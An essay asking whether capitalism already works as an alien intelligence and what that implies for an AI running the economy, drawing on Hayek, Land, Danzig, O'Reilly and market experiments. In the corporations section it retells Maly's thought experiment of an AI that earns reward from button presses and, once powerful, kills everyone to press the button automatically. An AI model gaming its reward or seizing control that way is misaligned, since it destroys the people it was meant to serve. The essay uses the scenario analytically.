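# Is capitalism already an alien intelligence, and does that tell us whether an AI should run the economy?

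## What does it mean to call capitalism an intelligence?

Capitalism is a market system in which private owners hold most productive assets and run them for profit. A market system is a network of exchanges in which prices, rather than central commands, coordinate who makes and gets what. In recent decades, some writers have described capitalism as a kind of intelligence, a vast processor of information that nobody designed and that does not resemble a human mind. People now use this description in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) to cast doubt on hopes for a superintelligence, a hypothetical system that would far exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. One such hope is that an AI could run the economy better than markets do.

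People noticed long before computers that an economy can coordinate itself without anyone in charge. In the 1840s the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, visiting Paris, marvelled that a million people could sleep soundly in a city that would starve within days if supplies stopped. He points out in *There Are No Absolute Principles* (a chapter of his *Economic Sophisms*, published in English by Econlib) that eighty departments, the administrative districts of France, had worked that day to provision the city without a common plan, and that roughly the right amount of everything arrived. Seabright (2010), in *Who's in Charge?*, takes a city's bread supply as his example and concludes that nobody is in charge of it. A loaf on a London shelf depends on a farmer, a miller, a baker, a driver and whoever refined the driver's diesel. Most of them will never meet, and none of them is responsible for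 feeding London.

Bastiat concluded that a minister who tried to replace free exchange with his own contrivances, however clever, would multiply the city's suffering, which Bastiat admitted was already plentiful. The chapter is a polemic against tariffs, so applying it to an AI that runs the economy extends his argument. Bastiat credited the city's order to Providence, which had given people self-interest as a guide. Without Providence, his account is close to the modern claim that the city gets its bread without any mind, human or divine, having planned it.

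### Market, corporation and capital

Some writers who call capitalism an intelligence mean the market system, others mean the corporation, and others mean capital itself. The literature often switches between the three within a page, which matters because a statement can be true of one and false of another.

The market system is what feeds Paris. It has no charter, no headquarters and no one who can speak for it.

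A corporation has all of these. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, describes it as an artificial legal entity that the state creates, that can act economically on its own behalf, and that works out how best to achieve its goals. He concludes that it meets the standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent. The philosopher List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, takes a similar view of firms, courts and states, and adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. But he does not count unorganised collections, such as the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, as agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the opposing position, that groups, even corporations, have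 intentions only "as if", meaning that we describe them by analogy with people or the law declares that we should treat them that way.

Capital, in the sense that goes back to Karl Marx, is a process in which someone spends money on materials and labour, sells the product for more money, and spends the larger sum the same way again. At 10 per cent growth a round, 100 becomes 110, then 121, and about 259 after ten rounds. Writers who speak of capital as if it were alive have this process in mind, because it enlarges itself whoever the owner is. It needs markets and now runs mostly through corporations, but it is different from both. Markets can exist where workers or the state own the firms, and managers within a corporation direct much of its work through orders rather than prices.

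The argument about an AI-run economy is mainly about the market system, since that is what the AI would replace.

### Two definitions of intelligence

Whether the market system counts as intelligent depends heavily on the definition. The best-known general definition comes from the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They looked for what existing definitions of human and animal intelligence, from psychologists and others, had in common, and concluded that an agent is more intelligent the better it can achieve goals across many kinds of environment. This definition is still a standard reference point, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats it as one of the main candidates for a definition that applies to any system.

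Legg and Hutter spell out that the definition has three components: an agent, environments and goals. The agent sends actions to its environment. The environment returns observations together with a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In their toy example a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar won or missed is the reward. The full measure adds up an agent's performance over all computable environments:

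Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ ranges over the environments, V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments, which have a smaller K, get more weight.

In scoring the bread supply of Paris, prices might serve as the market's actions, and purchases and deliveries as its observations. The reward is harder to choose. It could be total output, profit, or the number of people who go to bed fed, and a market that does well on one of these may do badly on another. Nothing in the market determines which is right. The formal version is more permissive than the informal one. Legg and Hutter let π be anything that turns a history into a next action, including a human pushing buttons, and the reward comes from outside, so the agent need not contain its goal. An analyst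 could therefore choose a reward and compute a score for a market, but the goal would then be the analyst's. The informal version refers to an objective that the agent "actively pursues", so the market system does not qualify under it unless somebody can show that it has one.

The other definition is functional and makes no mention of goals. Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, applies the word "intelligence" to entities with a cluster of attributes, chiefly an opaque ability to receive information, process it and return decisions or information of higher value. Markets easily qualify because they take in bids, offers and purchases and return a price that people find more useful than the many facts behind it. Opacity matters because, as Danzig observes, people tend to demote any process they fully understand to "just computation". He counts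 markets as artificial intelligences, alongside bureaucracies and machine-learning systems, even though he calls them "mindless and purposeless". Nothing purposeless could be intelligent under Legg and Hutter's informal definition, which depends on goals.

Danzig's goal-free approach has a precedent. Most of the entries about AI in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) mention goals, but one refers only to processing information "properly" in a complex environment. Both "properly" and Danzig's "higher value" depend on someone's standard. A price is worth more than raw data because people want to trade on it. The functional definition therefore does involve purposes, but they belong to the people who use the output. This seems a good way to talk about tools, but it does not support the idea that the market has aims of its own.

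One shortcut is to pick something that markets do well and call that intelligence. The forum post *We shouldn’t fear superintelligence because it already exists* measures intelligence by the ability to produce goods and services, finds that markets outproduce unorganised humans, and declares them superintelligent. The comparison is sound, but being more productive than people without markets is much less than being better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A single measure can also make almost anything look intelligent. Legg and Hutter, discussing animal intelligence tests, note that if the measure were number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

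### Distributed, alien and without intent

People who call capitalism an intelligence usually add adjectives, such as "distributed." A distributed intelligence solves problems through many interacting parts, none of which holds the whole problem or its solution. The bakers and millers fit this description well.

"Alien" is more ambiguous. Danzig mostly takes such words as signs that something is unfamiliar. Markets and bureaucracies seemed artificial and dehumanising when they were new, but people complained less as they got used to them, and he expects the same to happen with machines. Others mean that the thing is built unlike a human mind, with no central point of view and nothing that corresponds to understanding. The argument depends on this second sense, which is about structure and so doesn't change with familiarity.

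Intent means representing a goal and choosing actions because they are expected to serve it. On List's account, an intentional agent has states that encode how things are, has states that encode how it would like things to be, and can act on the two together. His example is a man who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) uses the term more loosely, calling an entity an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, and concedes that this definition is shallow. On the looser definition, it might be convenient to say that a market "wants" something, but whether this is more than a convenient description is a separate question.

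Things can get steadily better at something without any intent. An optimisation process is any process that reliably improves outcomes by some measure, and the standard example is natural selection. Suppose one animal in ten thousand carries a heritable variant that gives it 1 per cent more offspring than its rivals. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. After a thousand generations it has grown about 21,000-fold, and carriers make up roughly two thirds of the population. Repeated over many variants, this process can produce an eye or a wing, though no animal planned it and selection follows no design. Competition among firms is superficially similar, because firms that lose money tend to close and profitable ones tend to grow, whether or not anyone understands why they are profitable.

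Two terms from economics describe what such a process can miss. An externality is a cost or benefit to third parties that the price of a transaction leaves out. For example, people who live beside the road breathe the bread lorry's fumes, and neither the bakery nor its customers compensate them. An objective function is the explicit measure that a planner or an AI is assigned to maximise. A planner whose objective function is tonnes of bread will favour heavy loaves and count stale ones in full. The damage can look much the same whether something is missing from prices because nobody in the transaction has to pay for it or missing from an objective function because whoever wrote it did not include it.

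### The argument in premises

An AI-run economy is an arrangement in which an AI system, not owners, buyers or officials, makes the main decisions on prices, production or distribution. The reasoning that connects it to the description of capitalism goes roughly like this:

1. A market system processes more information than any single mind could.
2. It does so without intent.
3. An AI able to run an economy would be like a market system in the respects that matter.
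4. Therefore, our experience with markets tells us something about whether to give such an AI control.

Few authors argue all the way from capitalism being an intelligence to whether an AI should run the economy. Kuipers was responding to worries about robot takeover and the Singularity (the idea that machine intelligence will run away from human control), and he thinks both risks are very small. Danzig wanted to know how societies could regulate machines. Anyone who reads either as giving an opinion on AI-run economies is adding the last step themselves.

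Premise 1 does not contain the word "intelligence", so the argument doesn't depend on how we define it. But the definitions do limit what we can conclude from calling markets intelligent. Someone who shows that markets are intelligent in the functional sense, and then warns of a rival mind with its own plans, has switched definitions. Premise 2 is plausible for the market system but false for corporations if List is right about them, so evidence about how corporations behave doesn't automatically apply to the market system. Premise 3 seems the most open to objection. Developers program an objective function directly into many modern AI systems, as *Aligned with Whom?* notes, but nobody wrote one for the market.

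The conclusion is vague on purpose, because people fill it in differently. The literature has no settled names for the versions, so these labels are this text's own:

- The warning argument: one inhuman optimiser already harms what it does not measure, so we should not install a stronger one.
- The no-replacement argument: the market already does this work, with knowledge that no single AI could gather.
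- The nothing-new argument: we have long lived with inhuman intelligences, so AI calls for familiar politics rather than special hope or fear.
- The argument from purpose, which is a reply to the others: an AI could aim at human welfare, and a market without intent cannot.

Bastiat's warning about the minister is an early form of the no-replacement argument. The forum post on superintelligence makes the nothing-new argument, reasoning that humanity has survived centuries of markets that are opaque and hard to align. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) offers material for the argument from purpose. It criticizes markets for allocating by ability to pay and for responding to wants, which advertising shapes, rather than to needs. But its proposal is milder than an AI-run economy. Advanced AI tools would lay out policy options within a democratic form of socialism.

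Premise 2 supports opposite conclusions in two of these arguments. In the warning argument, the absence of intent explains why markets harm things that have no price, and is a reason to fear a more powerful system of the same kind. People who argue from purpose see it instead as a defect that a designed system might not share.

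## Who has called capitalism an alien intelligence, and what did they mean?

When the British philosopher Nick Land calls capitalism an alien intelligence, he means capital. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, and Danzig mean markets as well as bureaucracies, while a larger group means corporations. They also disagree about whether what they describe is really intelligent, whether it has a goal, and whether it is cause for concern.

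### Capital as an invader

Land's version is the oldest of these and the strangest. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona quotes Land's 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", which describes what people take for the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". A fuller version of the sentence, on the quotation site Quotewise, adds that the invader must assemble itself entirely from its enemy's resources. The enemy is humanity, and the resources are presumably human labour, money and machines.

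Land seems to mean the part about the future fairly literally. *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*, a study of his theory of time, attributes to him the claims that the future is as real as the past and that it can interfere with the present. A less demanding reading uses two terms that Tyler explains in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*. "Teleonomy" is behaviour that looks goal-directed but needs no conscious intention. A "hyperstition" is an idea that makes itself true by helping to bring about the future it describes. For example, if investors believe that machines will soon do most work, they pay for chip factories and data centres, which makes that outcome more likely. The investors are acting on a belief about the future, so nothing has to travel back in time.

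Two decades later, in *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) told a conference that the identity of capitalism and AI had been his one guiding question for twenty years. "Teleological" means having to do with ends, so the claim is that capitalism and AI have the same end. Land goes further in a later interview, quoted in Tuomas's *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (2022), and says they are the same process.

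Land's 2014 argument starts from self-organisation, the appearance of order among parts that nobody arranged. Economists have long described markets this way, using terms such as "spontaneous order" and "catallaxy" (the order that emerges when many people trade with one another). In the early 1990s Land noticed that people who studied machines used much the same vocabulary. He credits Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, which drew on research into complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute. Land's examples include market economies, Stuart Kauffman's almost randomly wired circuits, and robots that researchers built from simple components and that behaved in ways nobody had programmed. Silicon Valley was also enthusiastic about deregulation and smaller government at the time. Land concluded that the talk about machines and the talk about markets were deeply connected, and asked his audience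 whether anyone could still usefully separate the two.

This is a weak argument. Markets and AI do both organise themselves, but so do many other things, including sand dunes and flocks of starlings, and nobody concludes that dunes and flocks are heading towards the same end. Land needs a further reason to think that markets or AI are heading towards any end, and in the 2014 remarks he mostly leaves this as a question.

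Tuomas traces Land's welcome of this invasion to his reading of the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who wrote about capitalism's tendency to break up fixed territories and customs. Land treats this as positive feedback, in which a change produces more of the same change, as when profits pay for better machines, which bring in more profits. Negative feedback dampens a change, as a thermostat does, and Land puts human attempts to regulate capital in this category. He calls these defences the "Human Security System" and sides with capital against them. According to Tuomas, his complaint about capital is that it is still too human, though an essay he published in 1988 was hostile to capital. Tyler notes that progress for Land no longer means freedom or justice, only more efficiency, adaptability and throughput, which gives someone who cares mainly about whether people get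 fed no reason to join him.

Tyler's main objection is that Land turns a historical tendency into a principle about what exists. Because capital looks autonomous, Land treats it as an agent. This makes exploitation and dispossession look like necessary effects of a larger process, and it leaves out the laws, conquests and class conflicts that produced them. Tuomas adds that Land dismisses Deleuze and Guattari's later warnings that breaking things up can do harm, and that he ignores the climate crisis. This seems right. A feedback loop runs only while its inputs last and nobody interrupts it, and showing that a loop exists does not show that every check on it will fail.

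Land's view also leaves little room for deciding whether an AI should run the economy, since he thinks the two are already becoming one thing. Judging from his argument, he would presumably see an AI that planned production around human needs as another brake, though he doesn't say so in the 2014 remarks.

Poliks and Trillo (2025), in *Exocapitalism*, also treat capital as inhuman, but with much less excitement. Wark (2026), in *Lifted AF*, a review of the book, quotes their description of capital as "an algorithmic germ", a mode of thought that could live in people, bacteria or silicon and can lie dormant until it has enough energy and computing power. It feeds on arbitrage, the profit from a gap between prices. A trader who buys at 90 in one place and sells at 100 in another earns 10 without making anything. Poliks and Trillo think capital increasingly escapes the business of making things,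 which they call "lift". A hotel company, for example, can stop running hotels and keep the brand, the finance and the data, while another firm employs the cleaners. They call people's attempts to attach themselves to the escaping capital "drag".

They agree with Land that capital has found a new host in the computer. But they think it has lost interest in humanity, whereas Land describes it as conquering humanity. In a comment reproduced by the bookseller Les presses du réel, the podcast New Models says that the "sexy AI alien" turns out to be slime mould, or perhaps yeast.

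Wark likes the language but doubts that capital can lift as far as the book suggests. Wark points out that software takes many hours of human work, and that the garment factory Poliks and Trillo describe as feudal is simply capitalism. Wark also notes the political conditions in which such theories appear. Deleuze and Guattari wrote after the defeats of 1968, Land under Thatcherism, and Poliks and Trillo during what Wark calls a neofascist turn. When popular movements are weak, capital looks like the only actor. That doesn't refute the theory, but it is a good reason to ask whether capital has become autonomous or its opponents have just been losing.

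### Markets and bureaucracies that calculate

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, posted on his blog on 28 November 2010, Shalizi says that the Singularity has already happened. He identifies it with the industrial revolution and says it was over by the end of 1918. He introduces the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion". He finds in the industrial revolution each thing people expect of a Singularity: technology that grows exponentially and unpredictably, a disorienting transformation of human life, the end of old limits on space and time, the fusion of people with machines, vast inhuman systems for processing information, and a relentless drive by those systems to expand. The systems are the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy, public or private. He says they treat people like straw dogs, the ritual figures that worshippers in ancient China threw away after the ceremony.

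Shalizi says systems like capitalism are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", although they never stop calculating. He picks the word "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" would make them sound too much like people, and he apologises even for "drive". People who cite the post as saying that capitalism is a superintelligence have missed these qualifications. His caution fits his argument, because if the systems are as novel and strange as he thinks, words for human minds, including "intelligence", will mislead us about them.

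Shalizi concludes that science fiction keeps placing in the future something that has already happened. He gives no advice on economic policy. His list also includes bureaucracy, so extending the post to AI-run economies doesn't clearly support either side. Someone who dislikes the market for its coldness would not escape that coldness by handing the market's work to a central office, whether staffed by clerks or an AI. Shalizi later returned to the theme with the political scientist Henry Farrell.

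Danzig groups markets and bureaucracies with machines and thinks all three share a method. Each reduces the world to narrow inputs, such as prices, boxes on a form, or digits, then looks for patterns in the inputs without any theory of what causes them. One of his examples is a falling barometer, which predicts rain well enough without explaining it. Another is Johannes Kepler, who spent four years trying to fit the planets' orbits to a shape and eventually found the ellipse without knowing why it worked. Isaac Newton explained why about two-thirds of a century later. Markets never reach an explanation like Newton's. The price of wheat may go up after a drought, but nothing in the price represents the drought.

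Of the three systems Danzig compares, his account of AI is the weakest. He was writing in January 2022 about the deep learning of the time, and he claimed that only humans have insight into causes. Large language models have since made that claim much more contentious. His account of markets does not depend on it, but the resemblance he sees among the three systems does.

The three also differ in how they get their data. In Danzig's terms, markets seduce, bureaucracies command and machines scavenge. In a market, a trader who hears of a frost in Brazil can profit by buying coffee early, and the purchase pushes up the price, so everyone else learns that something has happened. (Danzig credits Friedrich Hayek, among others, with this insight.) Bureaucracies make people register their names, land and income. Machines can neither entice nor compel people, so they collect what people leave behind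 online or simulate data.

This leads Danzig to ask why markets should survive once machines can take in more data and find patterns better than a crowd of traders. He answers that, at least for the foreseeable future, markets have a great many buyers and sellers gathering data for them. He leaves open whether and when computers will overtake the crowd, but insists that even a superintelligence is useless without data. He comes closer than the other authors to the question of whether an AI should run the economy, although he asks only whether machines might displace markets.

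Danzig infers that the regulation of machines will follow the same path as the regulation of markets. The crash of 1929 led to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the collapse of internet shares in 2001 to the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on corporate accounts, and the crisis of 2008 to further regulation. He expects accidents with machines to prompt similar demands for regulation, with less time to respond. He also thinks that testing a system before release, as engineers do with a new vehicle, will not be enough if the system keeps changing. He prefers the model of junior officials, whose employers train and certify them, then keep auditing them, and widen or withdraw their authority based on what they do. In the near term, he worries most about what existing markets and bureaucracies will do with machines.

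### Corporations with goals of their own

The claim is easiest to defend for corporations, because a company has a board and makes plans. Kuipers, who counts companies as intelligent agents, says that some of a company's knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the heads and habits of its staff. It reasons through set procedures, or through staff who check one person's proposal against the company's goals. He takes Apple's dismissal of its founder Steve Jobs in 1985 as evidence that a large company is a separate agent from even its most powerful member. He accepts that this could be described as some managers outvoting another, but says that this is how a corporation makes decisions, much as competing signals between neurons determine what a brain does.

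Kuipers thinks that companies have goals and that competition gives them something like a drive to survive, but he doubts that they are conscious. He therefore thinks they cannot feel the shame or guilt that keeps most people in line. But he doesn't think they have to behave like psychopaths. He reads American case law as allowing directors to consider employees, customers and the environment, as long as they can justify this by its long-term value to shareholders. He concludes that corporations should have responsibilities to match their rights. He touches on AI control only when he imagines a financial company with no humans, not even as shareholders, which he presents as a dystopia.

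The computer scientist Danny Hillis is less sure that anyone can hold corporations to account. In *Emergences*, Hillis (2019) describes corporations and nation states as intelligences far more powerful than people in some ways and weaker in others. They have already developed goals that don't quite match those of their founders, owners, employees or customers. Nobody at Facebook decided to help conspiracy theorists organise, he says, but the business model had that effect. As companies write their policies into software, an employee who thinks a rule is cruel or stupid increasingly has no way to bend it.

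To explain why no individual controls these entities, Hillis cites Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety, a principle from cybernetics. In his wording, a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls. For example, a manager who can give only two replies cannot deal properly with three problems that each need a different reply. Hillis takes more from the law than it supports, because the variety a controller needs depends on how precise the control has to be. A court can dissolve a company without understanding most of what goes on inside it. Hillis still wants people to work out how to control corporations now, before worrying about rules for hypothetical machines.

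The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who was in the audience, pointed out that people became healthier and safer on average as these large organisations spread, and said that corporate goals need not, in principle, conflict with human ones. Hillis answered that it depends on the balance of power, which technology may be shifting towards corporations.

Tim Maly suggested in 2013 how both of them could be right. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* starts from a thought experiment about an AI that earns a reward whenever a person presses a button to approve its answer. It behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and have the button pressed automatically. Its goal was always close to helping people, but not the same. Maly wonders if profit is like this. For a long time firms made money by inventing things that people wanted, but the largest may later have found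 it easier to reshape the world around themselves.

Maly presents this as a hasty sketch with "about a million caveats", chiefly that colonialism and racism make it hard to say how much good the pursuit of profit ever did. Another problem is that he moves from firms to capitalism as a whole and writes as if one AI had been pursuing profit all along, even though firms compete and what profits one may ruin another. The science-fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang have also compared corporations to AI.

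The economist Glen Weyl has a much friendlier version. In a November 2025 talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which can all do things that individuals cannot. One of his examples is kaizen, the Japanese system in which factory workers learn enough about the whole production process to improve their own part of it. This superintelligence consists of people who understand a little more about each other's work, so it is not very alien. Weyl warns about engineers who build AI apart from people. He thinks such systems are not very useful, and are dangerous because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable. An AI-run economy seems to be a clear case, though applying his warning to it extends his point.

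### A target that people chose

Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, writes about the financial market rather than capitalism as a whole. His 2017 book chapter *Our Skynet Moment*, named after the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, says that this market is already a rogue machine. He calls it a hybrid AI made of people and trading algorithms, but says it is "not yet intelligent or autonomous". He also admits that his picture of people living inside a larger organism is at best a metaphor.

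His argument is based on the "fitness function", which in computing is the score used to decide which candidate solutions survive. O'Reilly thinks Western economies have had several. After the Second World War governments aimed at full employment, but when inflation took off in the 1970s they switched to keeping prices stable. Meanwhile the economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that a company's only social duty was to make money for its shareholders, and a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling encouraged firms to pay managers in shares. By the 1980s the share price had become the fitness function.

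Share buybacks show what this does. A company that earns $100 million and has 100 million shares earns $1 a share. If it buys back 10 million of them and profits stay the same, it earns about $1.11 a share without making or selling anything more. O'Reilly cites the economist William Lazonick's finding that Fortune 500 companies spent $3.4 trillion on buybacks between 2004 and 2013, or 51 per cent of their profits. Another 35 per cent went on dividends, which left 14 per cent to reinvest.

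O'Reilly's conclusion is nearly the opposite of Land's. He says that no robots forced this on anyone and that "we chose it ourselves". He points to firms that work differently, such as the customer-owned retailer REI, as evidence that people could choose again. The metaphor blurs an important difference, because full employment was a government policy, while the share price constrains managers through their pay and their fear of dismissal. Nobody wrote either one as a function for the market as a whole.

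O'Reilly quotes a version of Goodhart's law, which says that anyone who targets a variable for long enough undermines its value. Full employment seemed a humane target, but he says it ended in runaway inflation. An AI's objective function would face the same risk. This weakens the argument from purpose one could build on his account, that if people picked a bad target for the market, they could give an AI a better one.

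In the table below, none of the three authors who write mainly about markets fully credits them with both intelligence and a purpose. Danzig says markets are intelligent but have no purpose, O'Reilly says they have a target but are not yet intelligent, and Shalizi stops short of saying they have either. The writers most willing to attribute both are describing corporations or capital, not the market system.

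| Author | What the entity is | Intelligent? | Has a goal? | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Capital | Yes, the same process as AI | Yes, its own growth | Welcome it |
| Poliks and Trillo | Capital | A non-human "mode of thought" | Drives indifferent to people | Rethink the critique of capitalism |
| Shalizi | Markets and bureaucracies | Not as we experience intelligence | A "drive", not a purpose | The Singularity is behind us |
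| Danzig | Markets, bureaucracies and machines | Yes, by pattern-finding | Not in markets | Regulate all three together |
| Kuipers | Corporations and similar bodies | Yes | Yes, including survival | Match rights with responsibilities |
| Maly | Firms, then capitalism | Treated as an AI | Profit | The feared AI is already here |
| Hillis | Corporations and nation states | Yes, in some respects | Yes, emergent ones | Learn to control these first |
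| O'Reilly | The financial market | Not yet | Shareholder value, which people chose | Change the target |
| Weyl | Corporations, democracies, religions, cultures | Yes, superintelligent | Those of the community | Keep AI and people together |

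## How can a market solve problems that no participant understands?

Bastiat thought that Providence fed Paris through people's self-interest. The economist Friedrich Hayek explained this by prices. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) points out that if one mind had all the facts about a society's resources, techniques and wants, finding the best use for everything would be a matter of logic. But nobody has all the facts, and many of them are small, local and soon out of date. A shipper may know, for example, that a steamer is about to sail half empty. Hayek used this as an objection to central planning.

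### What a user of tin needs to know

In Hayek's example, tin has become scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has disappeared. Users of tin don't need to know which, only that tin now earns more elsewhere and that they should use less of it.

Suppose buyers want 100 − 10p tonnes of tin at a price of p, and mines offer 20 + 10p. The two amounts match when p is 4, and 60 tonnes are sold. The 20 is the output of an old mine that produces the same amount whatever the price. When that mine closes, supply falls to 10p. At the old price buyers still want 60 tonnes but the other mines offer only 40, so buyers who would go short bid more. The price rises to 5, where buyers want 50 tonnes and the mines offer the same amount. Buyers close half of the 20-tonne gap by using 10 tonnes less, and the remaining mines close the other half by digging 10 tonnes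 more.

A toymaker who gets 4.50 of value from a tonne of tin bought it when the price was 4 and stops buying at 5. A cannery that gets 9 from it keeps buying and earns less. A mine that can dig an extra tonne for 4.70 can now sell it at a profit. The toymaker and the cannery need to know the price and what tin is worth to them, and the mine needs to know the price and its own costs. None of them needs to know about the closure, and nobody needs the formulas.

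The example also supports Hayek's claim that the cause of the scarcity doesn't matter. Suppose the old mine stays open, but a new industry wants 20 tonnes at any price. Demand becomes 120 − 10p, supply is still 20 + 10p, and the price again rises to 5. Total sales are now 70 tonnes, but the old users cut back from 60 to 50, as they did when the mine closed.

The price rise also determines which buyers go without tin. Suppose each of the original 60 buyers wants one tonne, and an official who knows only that tin is short cuts off ten of them at random. Those ten would have valued their tin at about 7 each, so the loss is about 70. The price rise instead removes the ten who value it at between 4 and 5, a loss of about 45. "Value" here means willingness to pay, which depends on how much money a buyer has as well as on how badly the buyer needs tin.

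Bowles (2022), in *Frederick Hayek's economy of knowledge*, describes a price in Hayek's account as both a message and a motivation. The toymaker could learn from a newsletter that tin is scarce, but a higher price also gives her a financial reason to use less of it. Hayek called the result a "marvel" but didn't claim it was perfect. He said tens of thousands of people would move in the right direction, and that economists' habit of assuming perfect knowledge had given them a misleading standard for judging prices.

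His account explains what a price does after it has moved much better than it explains how the price gets from 4 to 5. Textbooks usually fill this gap with an imaginary auctioneer, who calls out prices, hears how much everyone would buy and sell, and adjusts the prices until the totals match, before anyone trades. Economists call this process tâtonnement, French for "groping". Real traders have to find the price themselves, and Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, calls tâtonnement a fiction that people rarely see in practice.

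### Traders who bid at random

Laboratory experiments suggest that the rules of trading have a lot to do with whether traders find the price at which supply equals demand. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin let people walk around and bargain in pairs, and prices were volatile. In 1962 Vernon Smith instead used a continuous double auction, in which everyone can see all the bids, offers and trades. As Gjerstad and Shachat recount in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Smith's prices quickly approached the level where supply equals demand.

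Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder removed almost all of the traders' intelligence from the experiment. Sunder taught a course on computer trading at Carnegie Mellon University, where his students first traded by hand and then wrote programs to trade for them. When the students asked him to write one too, he and Gode produced a program with a single line of code.

Gode and Sunder set up a market with six buyers and six sellers of an unnamed good. Each seller had a private cost for each unit (34 for the first and 46 for the second, in one case), and each buyer had a private value for each unit. No trader knew anyone else's figures. Theory predicted a price between 82 and 86. The "zero-intelligence" sellers were programs that picked a random price between their cost and 200, and the buyers were programs that picked one between zero and their value. They had no memory, did not learn and did not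 try to get a good deal. Their only restriction, which Gode and Sunder described as a budget, was that they could not propose a price at which they would lose money.

They measured success by allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. If a buyer who values a unit at 100 gets it from a seller whose cost is 40, the gain is 60, whatever price they agree on. The students and the random programs both achieved about 99 per cent. Sunder says he and Gode were so sure this was a mistake that they spent months looking for bugs. They found many, but none that changed the result. Another set of programs picked prices from the full range and could trade at a loss. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that their prices did not converge and their efficiency was lower, at around 90 per cent or less.

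Random bids work because the limits on them contain information. A buyer who values a unit at 100 and picks a price at random up to 100 will outbid one who picks at random up to 50 three times out of four. Low-cost sellers tend to undercut high-cost ones for the same reason. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest offer, so units tend to go from the lowest-cost sellers to the buyers who value them most. Sometimes a buyer with a low value happens to bid high enough to displace one with a high value. In Sunder and Gode's simple mathematical model of this, expected efficiency was still about 80 per cent in the worst case, with an unlimited number of traders who ought not to trade.

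Sunder concludes that market outcomes can be largely independent of how well individuals behave, and Ladley says that the high efficiency comes mainly from the market mechanism rather than the traders' strategy. If that is right, much of what looks like intelligence in a market comes from its rules of exchange. This would fit Danzig's view that markets are intelligent but mindless.

Gjerstad and Shachat reject both of Gode and Sunder's main claims. Their first objection is that the random traders' prices never settle. They ask whether anyone would say a wheat market had converged just because the day's last contract sold near the predicted price, after earlier ones had sold for $624, $371, $736, and so on. In their comparison, the typical spread of prices within a trading period (the median standard deviation) was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. Programs that used a simple rule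 to learn which offers others were likely to accept had a spread of 1.74, almost the same as people.

Their other objection is to the "budget". An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because it has no information about that value. The no-loss rule therefore depends on the traders having enough sense to refuse a bad deal, and it accounts for the difference between the programs that did well and those that did badly. Sunder accepts that his traders need the judgement to avoid losses, but he considers this form of rationality so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from the market's own rules on settling debts. The critics seem to have the stronger argument. The condition is weak, but it is part of the motivation that Bowles says a price supplies, and the result fails without it.

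The result also depends on a detail of the auction that most readers had missed. In Gode and Sunder's version, every trade cancels all outstanding bids and offers, so everyone picks a new random price. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this feature and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough for an efficient outcome. Learning becomes very useful, whereas with the cancellations it had been slightly harmful. Presumably the new prices had substituted for learning by giving a trader with an unlucky price another chance.

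The double auction is also a favourable case. *Institution vs. Behavior* (2023) describes it as robust even when nobody enforces its rules perfectly. But supermarkets post fixed prices and most workers don't auction their labour. Ladley also cites work by Sunder and Antoni Bosch-Domènech in which efficiency fell when traders could take part in several linked markets, and an economy is made up of linked markets.

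The experiment shows that a market can do well without clever traders. But Gode and Sunder gave each trader its costs and values at the start, so the experiment doesn't show how traders acquire the local knowledge that Hayek cared about. A real toymaker has to work out what tin is worth to her, perhaps by testing another metal or guessing what children will want at Christmas.

### A market that reasons about mathematics

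Another line of work proves that an imaginary market can reason well. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, published *Logical Induction*, a paper on how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted.

The definition of pi determines whether some very distant digit is a 7, so under standard probability theory a perfectly consistent reasoner should already put the probability of a 7 at 1 or 0. Someone without time to calculate the digit would more sensibly put it at 10 per cent.

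In Garrabrant's market, a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10 per cent. The traders are computer programs, including every program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Each day a separate process proves a few more theorems, and each trader submits a rule for how much to buy or sell at any given prices.

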